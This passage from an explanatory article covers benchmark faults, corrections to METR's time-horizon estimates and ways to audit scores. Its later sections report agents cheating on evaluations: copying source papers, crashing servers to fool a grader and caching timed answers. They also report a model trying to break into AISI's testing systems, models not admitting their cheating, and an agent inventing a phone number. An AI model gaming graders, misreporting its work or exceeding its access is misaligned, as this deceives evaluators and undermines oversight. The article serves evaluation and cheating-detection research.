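After the repairs, the models did better on these questions than on the rest of the exam. Grok scored 43% on them and, by the same arithmetic, about 24% on the others. One likely reason is that the exam's organisers rejected questions that leading models of the time could already answer. An easy question with a wrong answer key passes that filter because the models' correct answers are marked wrong, so the filter selects for errors as well as difficulty.

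### Whether AI-assisted audits favour the models

Another possible reason is that the reviewers moved the answer key towards the models' answers. If reviewers mainly check questions where models disagree with the key, they will miss those where both are wrong in the same way, so their corrections will mostly raise scores. They may also accept a model's persuasive argument too readily, especially if solving the problem independently would take days.

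The FrontierMath results contain a possible sign of this. GPT-5.5 reportedly found many of the errors, according to abvx. Digital Applied, a consultancy that collected scores from several leaderboards, gives figures for GPT-5.5 and a Google system called AI co-mathematician on both versions of Tier 4. Converted into numbers of problems, they compare with GPT-5.4 Pro's as follows:

| System | Solved before, of 48 | Solved after, of 41 | Increase |
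|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 18 | 24 | 6 |
| AI co-mathematician | 23 | 31 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5 | 17 | about 29 | about 12 |

Epoch AI corrected only 12 problems in Tier 4, so GPT-5.5 must have either solved all 12 or done better on the unchanged problems than it did the first time. Such a large gain would be expected if the reviewers had favored GPT-5.5's answers, but with so few problems, luck or a change in settings could also explain it.

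The best evidence that most of the new answers are right comes from other companies' models. Anthropic's Fable 5 scored 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, and Anthropic's models had no reported role in the audit. Two models from different companies would seldom reach the same twelve-digit number through separate mistakes. They could still misread a question in the same way, so their agreement is strong evidence but not proof.

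Agreement among models is weaker evidence on Humanity's Last Exam, where many answers are a word or a short phrase and models may have learned the same misconception from the same textbooks. Zhai and colleagues had specialists examine every question, including those on which models agreed with the key, and did not count agreement among models as proof. However, the experts who made the final decisions could see the models' answers, and a blind review would have been more convincing.

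The scores are somewhat reassuring. Each model still failed about half of the repaired questions, so the reviewers can't simply have adopted any one model's answers. Alibaba's own model, Qwen3-Max-Thinking, gained 8.2 points on the whole exam, slightly less than the average of 9.0.

Zhai and colleagues also point to the confidence that models stated with their answers. On questions with faulty wording, confidence rose by about 2 to 11 points after the repair, which suggests the new wording was clearer. Across all the faulty questions, confidence also matched accuracy much better after the repair. This better match is weak evidence, because it would also appear if reviewers had changed the answer key to match answers the models were already confident about.

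### What human reviewers can settle

People can check some answers without relying on any model. For one of the exam's mathematics questions, the answer key gave a formula that was supposed to hold for every whole number n, but working out the first few cases showed that it didn't.

The correct answers to other questions depend on what the author meant. One question was about speculative decoding, a technique in which one language model drafts text and another accepts or rejects each token. The question was what share of the drafted tokens would be accepted if the same model did both jobs. The original answer was slightly below 100%, because computer chips introduce small rounding differences. The reviewers changed it to exactly 100%, which is correct in theory. An engineer might reasonably defend the original answer, so the fair remedy is to specify in the question whether rounding counts.

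The results varied widely by subject. Among the questions that had not passed the first check, reviewers found that about 37% of the mathematics answers and 38% of the biology and medicine answers were wrong. In physics, engineering and the humanities, they usually could not decide, either because the team lacked the right specialist or because the experts disagreed. The corrected exam scores appear to include these unsettled questions, so the scores may still be too low.

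FrontierMath may still contain errors. The 12% to 13% of problems that Fable 5 failed could be too hard for it or faulty. As of December 2026, the change log in Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) listed no further corrections.

The corrections hardly changed the order of the models. Epoch AI describes the FrontierMath rankings as similar, and the seven models in the table for Humanity's Last Exam stayed in the same order, apart from a tie that the corrections broke. This is expected when the faults lower every model's score in roughly the same proportion. The original scores would have served almost as well for choosing between two models, but they would have badly misled anyone asking how much research-level mathematics AI could do or whether progress was slowing.

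Epoch AI's newest mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath Erdős, needs no answer key. It was released in September 2026 and consists of 68 problems that nobody had solved as of August, according to Epoch AI's *AI in math*. Models have to prove or disprove each statement in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. People still had to translate the problems into Lean, and a mistake in the translation could make a statement trivial or change its meaning.

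## Corrections to METR's estimates of AI task length

METR's time horizon expresses a model's ability in human working time. People often use it to judge how fast AI is advancing, but it depends on the same kinds of instructions, graders and agent software that lowered scores in the earlier cases. In January 2026, METR revised its tasks and changed its infrastructure, and its estimate for GPT-5 rose from 138 to 214 minutes. In March, it fixed a statistical mistake that had inflated its estimates for recent models.

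### From success rates to hours

A model's 50% time horizon is how long skilled people take on tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. It doesn't measure how long the model works, and agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how task length is measured. The tasks are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR times paid professionals as they attempt each task and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs one hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long. For some tasks, METR has no reliable times and relies on estimates. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) puts the share of such tasks at 29%.

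Each model then attempts every task several times, and METR fits a logistic curve to the results:

p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

Here p is the chance of success on a task of length t, and METR chooses the values of h and β that best fit the results. When t equals h, p is one half, so h is the 50% time horizon. The slope β determines how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. If h is two hours and β is 1, the curve predicts 67% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on four-hour tasks.

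The curve averages very uneven results. In one version of the estimates, GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. A task with a broken grader could easily go unnoticed among those GPT-5 always failed.

### How a few tasks move the estimate

Long tasks are expensive to make, so the suite has few of them. *How to game the METR plot* criticizes the suite for having just 14 tasks in the range of lengths that decided the results for 2025's leading models. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours, yet its estimated horizon was only 59 minutes, because it solved none of the tasks lasting two to four hours and the fitted curve had to account for both results.

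Suppose a model solves 7 of 14 tasks that each take two hours, and one of its failures was due to a faulty grader. With the grader fixed, it solves 8 of 14. If these tasks alone set the curve's position, the horizon would rise from 2 hours to 2 hours 40 minutes with a β of 1. With a β of 0.6, roughly the value implied by METR's figures for Claude Opus 4.6, it would rise to about 3 hours 14 minutes. In practice, tasks of other lengths reduce the effect, but the longest tasks have few others close to them in length.

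In a March 2026 research note, METR recalculated Opus 4.6's time horizon without the 15% of tasks that are public, and the estimate fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Almost all of the drop came from removing the five tasks of RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems. Anthropic said it had not trained on these tasks, and METR thinks the model's successes on them were genuine.

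Failing easy tasks can lengthen a model's estimated horizon. When a METR researcher changed all of Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes to successes, its horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9. Failures on easy tasks flatten the curve of success rate against task length, and a flatter curve reaches 50% at a longer task length. Repairing a broken short task could therefore lower a strong model's estimate even though the model solves more tasks.

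### A threshold that agents had to exceed

Some of METR's tasks asked the agent to improve a result until it reached a stated score, but the grader passed only results that exceeded that score. An agent told to reach 90 would fail if it stopped at exactly 90, but could pass if it ignored the target and kept going. Anthropic says in its guide to evaluations that this mismatch penalised models like Claude for following the instructions.

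Kirgis and colleagues report that a scoring bug in HCAST, the collection that supplies most of METR's tasks, led to a 16% underestimate of Claude Sonnet 4.5's performance. This appears to be the same fault. They cite a METR post but don't specify whether the 16% refers to the time horizon or the success rate.

If it refers to the horizon, the error was small compared with METR's uncertainty. METR's estimate for Sonnet 4.5 on the old tasks was 122 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 59 to 252. But the fault didn't affect all models equally, so it could distort comparisons between them. For example, GPT-5's estimate on the same tasks was 138 minutes, only 13% higher.

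### The January 2026 revision

METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* describes a larger set of corrections. METR added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed 53, which took the suite from 170 tasks to 228. Of the changed tasks, 27 got a new definition, 13 got a new estimate of human time and 13 got both. METR changed or removed tasks mostly because their descriptions were confusing, their scoring had errors or agents could easily cheat on them. Fixing a scoring error can raise a model's estimated time horizon, while preventing cheating can lower it.

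METR also moved from Vivaria, its own software for running evaluations, to Inspect, which AISI developed. These are the estimates before and after the revision, in minutes, with 95% confidence intervals:

| Model | Old estimate | New estimate | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 5.4 (2.5–10.3) | 3.5 (1.6–6.9) | −35% |
| GPT-4 (November 2023) | 8.5 (4.0–16.1) | 3.6 (1.6–7.5) | −57% |
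| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 (28–94) | 60 (32–106) | +7% |
| o3 | 94 (48–165) | 121 (74–201) | +29% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 86 (44–144) | 101 (58–170) | +18% |
| GPT-5 | 138 (68–281) | 214 (117–480) | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 (110–1,268) | 320 (170–729) | +11% |

All the new estimates lie within the old intervals except the one for the later version of GPT-4, which is 3.6 minutes, just below the old lower limit of 4.0 minutes.

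The large percentage drops for GPT-4 probably reflect a small change in measured ability. Nguyen and Fithian found that AI systems succeed almost as often on 30-minute tasks as on 2-minute ones, so a model's horizon can change a lot within that range with little change in its ability. They calculate that going from 3 to 30 minutes is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

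### New tasks, repaired tasks and new infrastructure

METR ran some models with both kinds of software, which makes it possible to separate part of the effect. The estimates are again in minutes:

| Model | Old tasks, Vivaria | Old tasks, Inspect | New suite, Vivaria | New suite, Inspect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 9.2 | 6.0 | 6 | 5 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 | 59 | 56 | 57 |
| o3 | 94 | 78 | 116 | 119 |
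| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 122 | 164 | – | – |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 | 270 | – | 320 |

o3's increase came from the tasks. With Vivaria throughout, the new suite raised its horizon from 94 to 116 minutes, and switching to Inspect added only 3 more. For Opus 4.5, the new infrastructure slightly lowered the estimate and the new suite more than made up for it. The new infrastructure can't explain the 35% drop for the March 2023 version of GPT-4 either, because METR tested that model with Vivaria both times.

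On the old tasks, GPT-4o and o3 solved significantly more with Vivaria than with Inspect. METR thinks Vivaria's scaffold, including its prompts, drew slightly better work out of them. Sonnet 4.5's horizon rose by 34% with Inspect, yet its success rates on the tasks did not differ significantly between the two. That is another sign of how much a few results can move the horizon. (METR had also compared its scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex and found no significant advantage for either product.)

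The published figures don't separate the effect of the repaired tasks from that of the 73 new ones, which would require recalculating the horizons with the repairs but without the additions. A higher score on a repaired task shows that the old score was too low, but a higher horizon on a suite with different tasks may only mean that the new tasks suit the model better. METR thinks the additions probably have a slightly different mix of difficulty. The 55% increase in GPT-5's horizon therefore doesn't prove that faults in the old suite caused METR to underestimate it by a third. METR's infrastructure comparison didn't include GPT-5, so the effect of Inspect on GPT-5's estimate is also unknown.

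The revision also made recent progress look faster, because it lowered the estimates for older models and raised those for newer ones. For models released since 2023, the horizon's doubling time fell from 165 to 131 days. METR describes this as 20% more rapid progress, but a doubling time about 21% shorter means that growth is about 26% faster. Measured since 2019, the doubling time stayed at about 196 days, though METR kept the old estimates for the three earliest models.

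### The March correction

Until 3 March 2026, METR's calculation penalized steep curves. Statisticians use such penalties, called regularization, to stop a curve from following random variation too closely, but this one was strong enough to make every curve too flat.

A strong model succeeds at most of the tasks in the suite, so its 50% point lies near the long end. The penalty flattened the curve, which moved that point to longer tasks and made strong models' horizons too long. It tended to make horizons too short for weak models, which fail most of the tasks. Removing the penalty lowered recent models' 50% horizons by up to 20%.

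If the full 20% reduction applied to Opus 4.5, its estimate would fall from 320 to 256 minutes, more than cancelling January's increase. GPT-5's would fall from 214 to 171 minutes, still above the old 138. But the old estimates contained the same mistake, which mainly affected the length of the horizons on both versions, so January's percentage changes remain a reasonably fair comparison.

A 20% reduction is also well within the published uncertainty. The lower end of the new interval is 45% below the estimate for GPT-5 and 47% below the estimate for Opus 4.5.

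### What the confidence intervals leave out

METR calculates its confidence intervals by repeatedly resampling its task families, tasks and attempts, and refitting the curve each time. The intervals show how much the estimate would vary with a different selection of similar tasks. They don't account for a mistake in the formula or for grading that is consistently unfair to one developer's models.

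Most of the old tasks remained in the new suite, so the two estimates should agree more closely than estimates from entirely different tasks would. A correction that stays within the confidence interval can still be important, as GPT-5's 55% increase was. The intervals are more useful for judging how much to trust a single estimate than for judging whether a correction matters. When Opus 4.5 was estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, one METR researcher wrote that its true horizon might as easily be 3.5 hours as 6.5.

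Other reasonable choices could move the estimates further in either direction. In a March note, METR found that using different curves would lower recent models' horizons by up to 35%. Errors in estimating how long tasks take humans may matter as much. Roughly one in five of these estimates is wrong by more than a factor of four, and the longest estimates are the most likely to be too high. Correcting for this might lower Opus 4.6's horizon by 25% to 40%, although the calculation is very uncertain.

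METR also excludes attempts on which people failed, because they often failed for irrelevant reasons. But someone who gives up after six hours has shown that the task can take longer than that. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, included these failures and got horizons 28% to 47% longer. Because there are adjustments this large in both directions, it's hard to say whether METR's figures are too low or too high overall. The doubling time is much more robust, and changed by less than 10% in every version of ErnestScribbler's analysis.

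### Beyond the longest tasks

By spring 2026, the leading models were too capable for the suite to measure accurately. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Opus 4.6's time horizon, but the suite had no tasks longer than 30 hours. With a horizon of 12 hours and a β of 0.6, the curve predicts 37% success on a 30-hour task. The tasks were not long enough to find where the model's success rate would fall close to zero, so the estimate depended heavily on the assumed shape of the curve. In a reply to *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR*, METR conceded that it could not measure Opus 4.6's horizon accurately.

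In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its results and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. Above that level, METR could not use its task suite to distinguish a model slightly better than its predecessor from one that was far better.

Longer tasks are expensive to add because people also have to do them to measure how long they take. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more in the January suite. *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* estimates that timing two specialists on each of fifty 32-hour tasks would take at least 3,200 hours of work and could easily cost more than a million dollars.

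In January, Cotra predicted a horizon of about 24 hours by the end of the year. By March, Cotra considered that forecast much too low and thought METR might struggle to build tasks that could measure models released later that year.

In November 2026, METR published results on a new set of tasks, some far longer than the old ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that the abilities relevant to AI research are growing fast and becoming harder to measure. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR found that some abilities are still improving exponentially, but that models remain weaker at work requiring judgement than at coding. Horizons measured on the new set aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones because the tasks are different,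 and January's revision had already shown how much changing the tasks can affect the estimates.

The new task set also includes work that a program can't easily grade. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. The old set contained only automatically scored tasks, so even an accurate horizon would have revealed little about these abilities.

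## How to check a low score and a higher retest

METR corrected its estimates by reviewing tasks and formulas it had already used, and other testers can check a low score in much the same way. They can look for suspicious tasks, confirm that each one is possible, read the run logs, repair what is broken and run the test again. A higher score on the retest also needs checking for leaked answers, fooled graders and lucky runs.

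### Which tasks to suspect

If a leading model fails every one of many attempts at a task, Anthropic advises rechecking the instructions and the grader before blaming the model. Its guide also says that two experts in the field should independently agree on whether an answer passes, which can be checked without running a model. Suppose a task requires a script but doesn't specify where to save it, and the grader checks only one folder. An audit of Terminal-Bench found this kind of fault. One expert might accept a working script saved elsewhere while the other rejects it, and the task would then need rewriting.

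Tasks that strong agents fail more often than weak ones are also suspect. *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks* (2025) uses the statistics of psychological testing to explain why. If a benchmark measures a single ability, models that get one question right should be more likely to get any other question right. A question that breaks this pattern is more likely to be invalid. *Efficient Detection of Bad Benchmark Items with Novel Scalability Coefficients* (2026) lists causes including wrong answer keys and questions that test something other than the intended skill, such as coping with an odd format. *Are Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) ranks models by performance, fits a curve to each question's results across the ranking, and flags anomalies for review.

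Such statistics can help a tester choose which tasks to read, but they can't prove that a task is broken. A sound question may look odd because it requires an unusual skill, and with a dozen agents a few reversals will happen by chance. The correlations also miss any question that every model fails, because its scores don't vary. The tester has to list those questions separately.

### Reference solutions and run logs

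The tester can quickly run the reference solution. If it fails, the task or its environment is broken. If it passes, the tester still has to look at the agents' work.

Kirgis and colleagues set out four principles for reading logs:

1. Decide what claim the logs should support.
2. Check that the logs contain everything needed to judge that claim.
3. Write a rubric for labelling the logs, and compare the labels with human judgement.
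4. Measure how the labelled behaviour relates to success and failure.

How much evidence a tester needs depends on the claim. A few confirmed cases are enough to show that a coding agent sometimes deletes databases, so the search should flag anything doubtful, and people should then remove the false alarms. To estimate how far a fault lowered a score, the tester also needs to know how many cases the search missed.

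Logs often leave out important information. Readers need to see all of an agent's instructions to tell whether it broke a rule, and these may come from a mix of the benchmark, the scaffold and the model's developer.

Kirgis and colleagues wrote a rubric for τ-Bench Airline in which the judge first checks whether the agent broke the airline's written policy, and then whether it ignored what the customer wanted. The judge looks for a fault in the task, such as an answer key that contradicts the policy, only if the agent did neither. This order makes it harder for a judge to excuse the agent's own mistakes.

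AI models now do much of the log reading. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a US government body, had far more logs than its staff could read. CAISI's *Using transcript review tools to find cheating at scale* (2025) describes a system in which several AI reviewers read each log, along with the rubric, the official result and the intended solution. Each reviewer rates its confidence from 1 to 10 and cites the messages that support its finding. CAISI counted a finding if the average confidence was at least 5.

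According to CAISI's *Practices for detecting and preventing evaluation cheating*, the reviewers became much more reliable once they could see the intended solution. Before that, they often mistook a legitimate route to a hidden flag for a shortcut. CAISI also studied the logs the reviewers disagreed on to find where the rubric was unclear.

Reading the logs can show why a model failed, which a score alone doesn't. AISI's *Assuring agent safety evaluations by analysing transcripts* covers 6,390 logs and reports refusals and faulty tools among the problems. In some hacking tests, the model refused outright and ended the run, or stopped working on the task. Kirgis and colleagues point out that, without the logs, AISI might have concluded that the model lacked the skill. They also mention that the research group Transluce raised performance on a hacking test by 10% just by installing missing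 software packages.

People should then check a sample of the AI's labels, preferably on logs that weren't used to write the rubric. The sample has to include logs the AI did not flag, because checking only the flagged ones would reveal false alarms but not missed cases.

### Repairing the fault and running the test again

A fault that appears in many failed runs may have caused few of the failures. Suppose a tool crashed in 40 of an agent's 100 failed runs and in 30 of its 100 successful ones. The agent succeeded in 30 of the 70 runs with a crash, or 43%, and in 70 of the 130 runs without one, or 54%. The crashes probably caused some failures, but far fewer than 40. Even the 11-point difference could overstate their effect if crashes are more common on hard tasks. Kirgis and colleagues therefore advise against causal claims without an experiment. The obvious experiment here is to repair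 the tool and rerun the tasks.

The retest should use the same model and change only the suspected fault. It should also cover tasks the agent had passed, since a repair can turn invalid passes into failures.

One run before and one after may not be enough to show a real gain. Bjarnason and colleagues ran several agents on SWE-bench Verified ten times each with identical settings. Scores typically had a standard deviation of around 1.5 points, so the difference between two single runs has a standard deviation of about 2.1. A gain of less than about 4 points could easily be chance. To detect a true gain of 2 points with 80% probability, a tester would need about ten runs of each setup.

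Scores still varied with the randomness setting at zero, because the software and hardware that run a model introduce small differences. The zero setting also lowered DeepSWE-preview's average with one scaffold from 31.4% to 20.4%. A tester who chose that setting to get stable results would have underestimated the model by 11 percentage points.

### Answers that agents find instead of working out

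CAISI searched its old logs for runs in which the agent had succeeded by cheating. Hamin and Edelman report in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* that on Cybench, the set of professional hacking challenges, agents succeeded in at least 0.3% of runs by finding flags or walkthroughs on the internet. On SWE-bench Verified, agents succeeded in at least 0.1% of runs by looking up or installing a newer version of the code that already contained the fix. These are shares of all runs, so they correspond directly to percentage points of the score, and both are tiny.

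Shortcuts can greatly inflate a score. In *Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026), Shao, Chen and colleagues at Tencent and two universities used an AI judge to audit 2,385 logs from 15 benchmarks. The worst result was for Frontier Science, a set of research problems based on published papers. GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.6 passed in 494 of 960 runs, and the judge attributed 331 of those passes to shortcuts. In most of the 331, the agent had found the source paper and copied from it.

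Striking out all 331 would cut the pass rate from 51% to 17%. This would wrongly exclude any of those runs that could have succeeded without the paper, and it would still count copied answers that the judge missed. In a human-labelled sample, the judge missed 9 of 38 copied answers and wrongly flagged 2 of 12 that were not copied.

Shao and colleagues estimated the score inflation at 0.45 on a scale from 0 to 1, because runs that closely matched the source paper averaged 0.85 and the others averaged 0.40. The two groups may have differed in other ways, so a retest with the papers blocked would be more convincing. The 67% rate isn't typical of agent benchmarks, since the audit found no shortcuts in five of the sets of logs.

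Cutting off internet access prevents most of this, but it can cause an underestimate if the task needs online material. CAISI now runs its programming tests offline and lets agents in hacking tests install software and visit a list of approved sites. It also relaxed a rule that had forbidden agents to look up more information about a vulnerability. Human researchers routinely download a program's source code to study it, so the old rule banned a legitimate method.

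### Graders that agents exploit

In CAISI's version of CVE-Bench, agents must exploit a particular known flaw on a server. Hamin and Edelman found that in at least 4.8% of runs, the agent passed without using the flaw, by crashing the server with a crude flood attack or something similar. The grader checked only whether the server was down, much as the crash detector in the Naptime tests had accepted crashes unrelated to the memory flaw. At that rate, an agent that exploited the flaw in 20% of runs would score about 25%. CAISI has since told agents that passing this way will count as a failure.

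An agent can get an inflated score without doing anything clever. Shao and colleagues describe a grader that gave full marks to an empty submission. In another case, a speed test used the same inputs for its warm-up and its timed run, so an agent could store the answers during the first and look them up during the second. Storing results is a normal programming technique, so the code alone would not have looked suspicious.

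AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports that all the models it checked sometimes broke the rules of its hacking tests. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* gives the rate for GPT-5.4 as 14.1%. These were attempts to cheat, and most may not have affected a score. AISI reviews the logs behind its published results by hand and knows of no successful cheating that has inflated those results.

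Asking a model what it did is a poor check. The models did not consistently admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. Their written reasoning often didn't mention it either.

A broken task can produce a false pass if the model cheats. One of AISI's tasks was impossible because of a configuration error, and the model working on it ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's testing systems. The attempt failed, but if it had succeeded, the score would have shown a pass on a task with no solution. A pass on a task the tester knows to be impossible is therefore a good reason to read the log.

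### The best of many runs

Testers can also inflate a score without any cheating by running a test several times and reporting the best result as typical. In Bjarnason and colleagues' experiments, Qwen3-32B with one scaffold averaged 23.9% over ten runs, which ranged from 21.4% to 26.4%. Publishing only the best run would have overstated the average by 2.5 points. *SaaS-Bench* (2026), a test of office work in business software, found that Claude Opus and Qwen had the same best score, 0.80, but Qwen's results varied so much that its best score was not reproducible.

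When a tester tries ten prompts or scaffolds and reports the highest score, that score probably reflects some luck as well as a better setup. A simple remedy is to run the best setup again and publish the new score.

In *The Capability Frontier*, Fowler, Smith and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for groups of models. They wanted to know how much better a system could do than the best single model if it sent each question to the model most likely to answer it correctly. They gave 21 models ten attempts at every question in 16 benchmarks. The best single model on each benchmark averaged 82.4%.

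A single run gives a fair estimate of how often a model succeeds on one attempt. It understates what people can achieve if they can recognise a correct answer and can try several times or use several models. Taking the highest observed success rate for each question overstates what they can achieve, because the model with the highest rate was usually lucky.

The effect can be large on a single question. Suppose all 21 models have exactly a 50% chance of answering it correctly. After ten attempts each, the most successful model will have got it right about 79% of the time on average, although choosing that model for the next attempt gives only a 50% chance. If the attempts are independent and their results follow a bell curve, the inflation is approximately:

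inflation ≈ σ × √(2 × ln L / G)

L is the number of models, G is the number of attempts per model, and σ is the standard deviation of a single attempt. The inflation increases with more models and decreases with more attempts. In this simple case, quadrupling the attempts per model halves the inflation.

One of Fowler and colleagues' corrections extrapolates this trend. They calculate the naive maximum with increasing numbers of attempts, fit a curve to its decline, and estimate where it would level off with unlimited attempts. With the simplest curve, quadrupling the attempts halves the inflation. If the naive maximum were 60% with four attempts per model and 55% with 16, the inflation would have fallen from 10 points to 5, and the estimated true value would be 50%. This curve fits well only from about 50 attempts, and Fowler and colleagues had ten, so they used a more flexible curve and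 tested it on artificial data with a known answer.

Their other correction is a statistical model in which each question has a difficulty and a topic, and each AI model has an aptitude for each topic. It uses all the results to estimate the chance that a given AI model will answer a given question correctly. A lucky streak on one question counts for less if the same AI model does badly on similar ones. The highest of these estimates should be less inflated than the highest raw result, though this depends on how well the assumed structure fits the data.

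The extrapolation method lowered the average for the ideal choice of model only from 89.4% to 88.8%. Luck matters little on questions that a model nearly always gets right or wrong. The correction was larger on the programming benchmark BigCodeBench, where the average fell from 53.6% to 49.1%.

The paper's subtitle, which says that benchmarks miss 82% of model performance, is misleading. The 82% is the average reduction in errors when all 21 models answer each question ten times and a perfect judge picks a correct answer at no cost. Average accuracy rises from 82.4% to 95.2%, while the average cost per question rises from about 17 cents to more than $9. On GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice test with four options, this method scores 100%, but 210 random guesses per question would almost certainly include the right option too. The 82% also describes the models as a group, so it doesn't show that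 anyone underestimated a particular model.

### Passing a test and doing useful work

A retest can be free of cheating and luck and still be weak evidence of how useful a model is. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) examined this for SWE-bench Verified. Four maintainers, who decide which changes their projects accept, reviewed 296 pull requests (PRs, or proposed code changes) by five AI models without knowing whether a person or an AI had written them. The maintainers would not have merged about half of the PRs that had passed the benchmark's tests.

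That proportion is adjusted for the maintainers' inconsistency. They also reviewed human-written fixes that the projects had merged, and accepted only 68%, so METR divided each model's acceptance rate by 0.68. After this adjustment, the models did 24 percentage points worse with the maintainers than with the automatic tests, compared with 35 points worse before it.

Some rejected fixes had only stylistic faults, but others had passed the tests even though they broke other parts of the program or failed to solve the reported problem. However, the agents had only one attempt and couldn't respond to a reviewer, as a human developer would. METR thinks better prompting could remove many of the faults, so the acceptance rate may itself be an underestimate.

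The maintainers also reviewed fixes that had failed the tests, and found wrongly rejected work on only one of 27 tasks. This is compatible with OpenAI's finding that many of the benchmark's tests are unfair, because an agent can fail an unfair test with a fix that is also bad. OpenAI asked whether a test would reject some valid fix, whereas METR asked whether the agent's actual fix was good enough to merge.

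In a similar case from customer service, GPT-4 Turbo and Gemini 2.5 Flash had about the same pass^5 on the sound tasks in τ-Bench Airline, but Kirgis and colleagues found that customers could talk GPT-4 Turbo into breaking the airline's policy roughly four times as often as Gemini. Both models are old, but the difference would have mattered to an airline choosing between them.

### Objections to reading logs

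Reading logs takes time and money. A single log can run to millions of tokens, and a tester with a fixed budget might prefer to spend it on more runs. Kirgis and colleagues respond that a judge reads each log only a few times, whereas an agent has to process its growing history at every step. This is a good answer on computing costs, but people still have to check the labels. AISI says this verification slows down its results. It adds that cheating badly affected METR's evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, so skipping verification has drawbacks too.

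The AI judges also make mistakes, and checking them with more AI judges could go on forever. On τ-Bench Airline, GPT-5 found 92% of the tasks that the researchers considered faulty and Claude Sonnet 4.5 found 96%, but both also flagged many sound tasks. Kirgis and colleagues argue that looking for one specific behaviour in a log is much easier than doing the task. The results support using AI judges to pick out cases for people to decide more than they support using them to correct scores automatically.

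Human reviewers disagree too, as Amazon's separate audit of the airline tasks showed. A corrected score is more credible if it comes with the list of disputed tasks, so readers can recalculate it.

Better benchmark design would certainly help, but these checks would still be needed because designers can't foresee everything an agent will do. Anthropic describes a flight-booking task that Claude Opus 4.5 failed because it found a loophole in the airline's policy and got the customer a better result than the answer key allowed. Several teams had carefully reviewed SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench before release, but most of the known faults surfaced only when stronger agents ran into them.

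Whether it matters how an agent succeeded depends on the claim being tested. An agent that breaks into the testing system to steal a flag has shown real hacking skill, and a tester worried about dangerous abilities should take note. But the run is no evidence that the agent can solve the puzzle the flag was protecting.

### Open-world evaluations

Some researchers now supplement benchmarks with a few long, realistic trials that people follow closely. Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues, in *Open-world evaluations for measuring frontier AI capabilities*, argue that benchmarks can underestimate the best agents because testing on hundreds of tasks leaves little money for each one. A benchmark also can't have a person standing by to deal with a CAPTCHA or a crashed program. In an open-world evaluation, a person can step in when an agent meets an obstacle unrelated to the ability being tested, provided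 the report records the help.

For its first trial, the team had Claude Opus 4.6 build a simple breathing-exercise app and get it into Apple's App Store. Two dry runs exposed faults in the setup, which the team could fix before the real attempt. The team told the agent it was being evaluated and which requests for help were acceptable, because they feared it might otherwise avoid asking and get stuck.

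The agent built and submitted the app in 45 minutes, and Apple approved it ten days later. People stepped in five times, four because of Apple's requirements or faults in the setup and once because the agent couldn't find login details it already had. The trial cost about $1,000, including $25 for building and submitting the app. Most of the rest went on checking every five minutes whether Apple had replied. The team warned Apple a month before publishing, since spammers could soon do the same thing thousands of times.

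Even a single success under favourable conditions is a useful early warning. But Kapoor and colleagues accept that such trials can't rank models, because chance could easily affect the results more than the difference between the models does. Other researchers also can't repeat a trial exactly, because websites and review procedures change.

Success can also hide mistakes here, as it can on a benchmark. The agent invented a phone number for Apple's review form instead of asking for a real one. Apple approved the app anyway, and the team noticed the fake number only in a later round of reading the logs.
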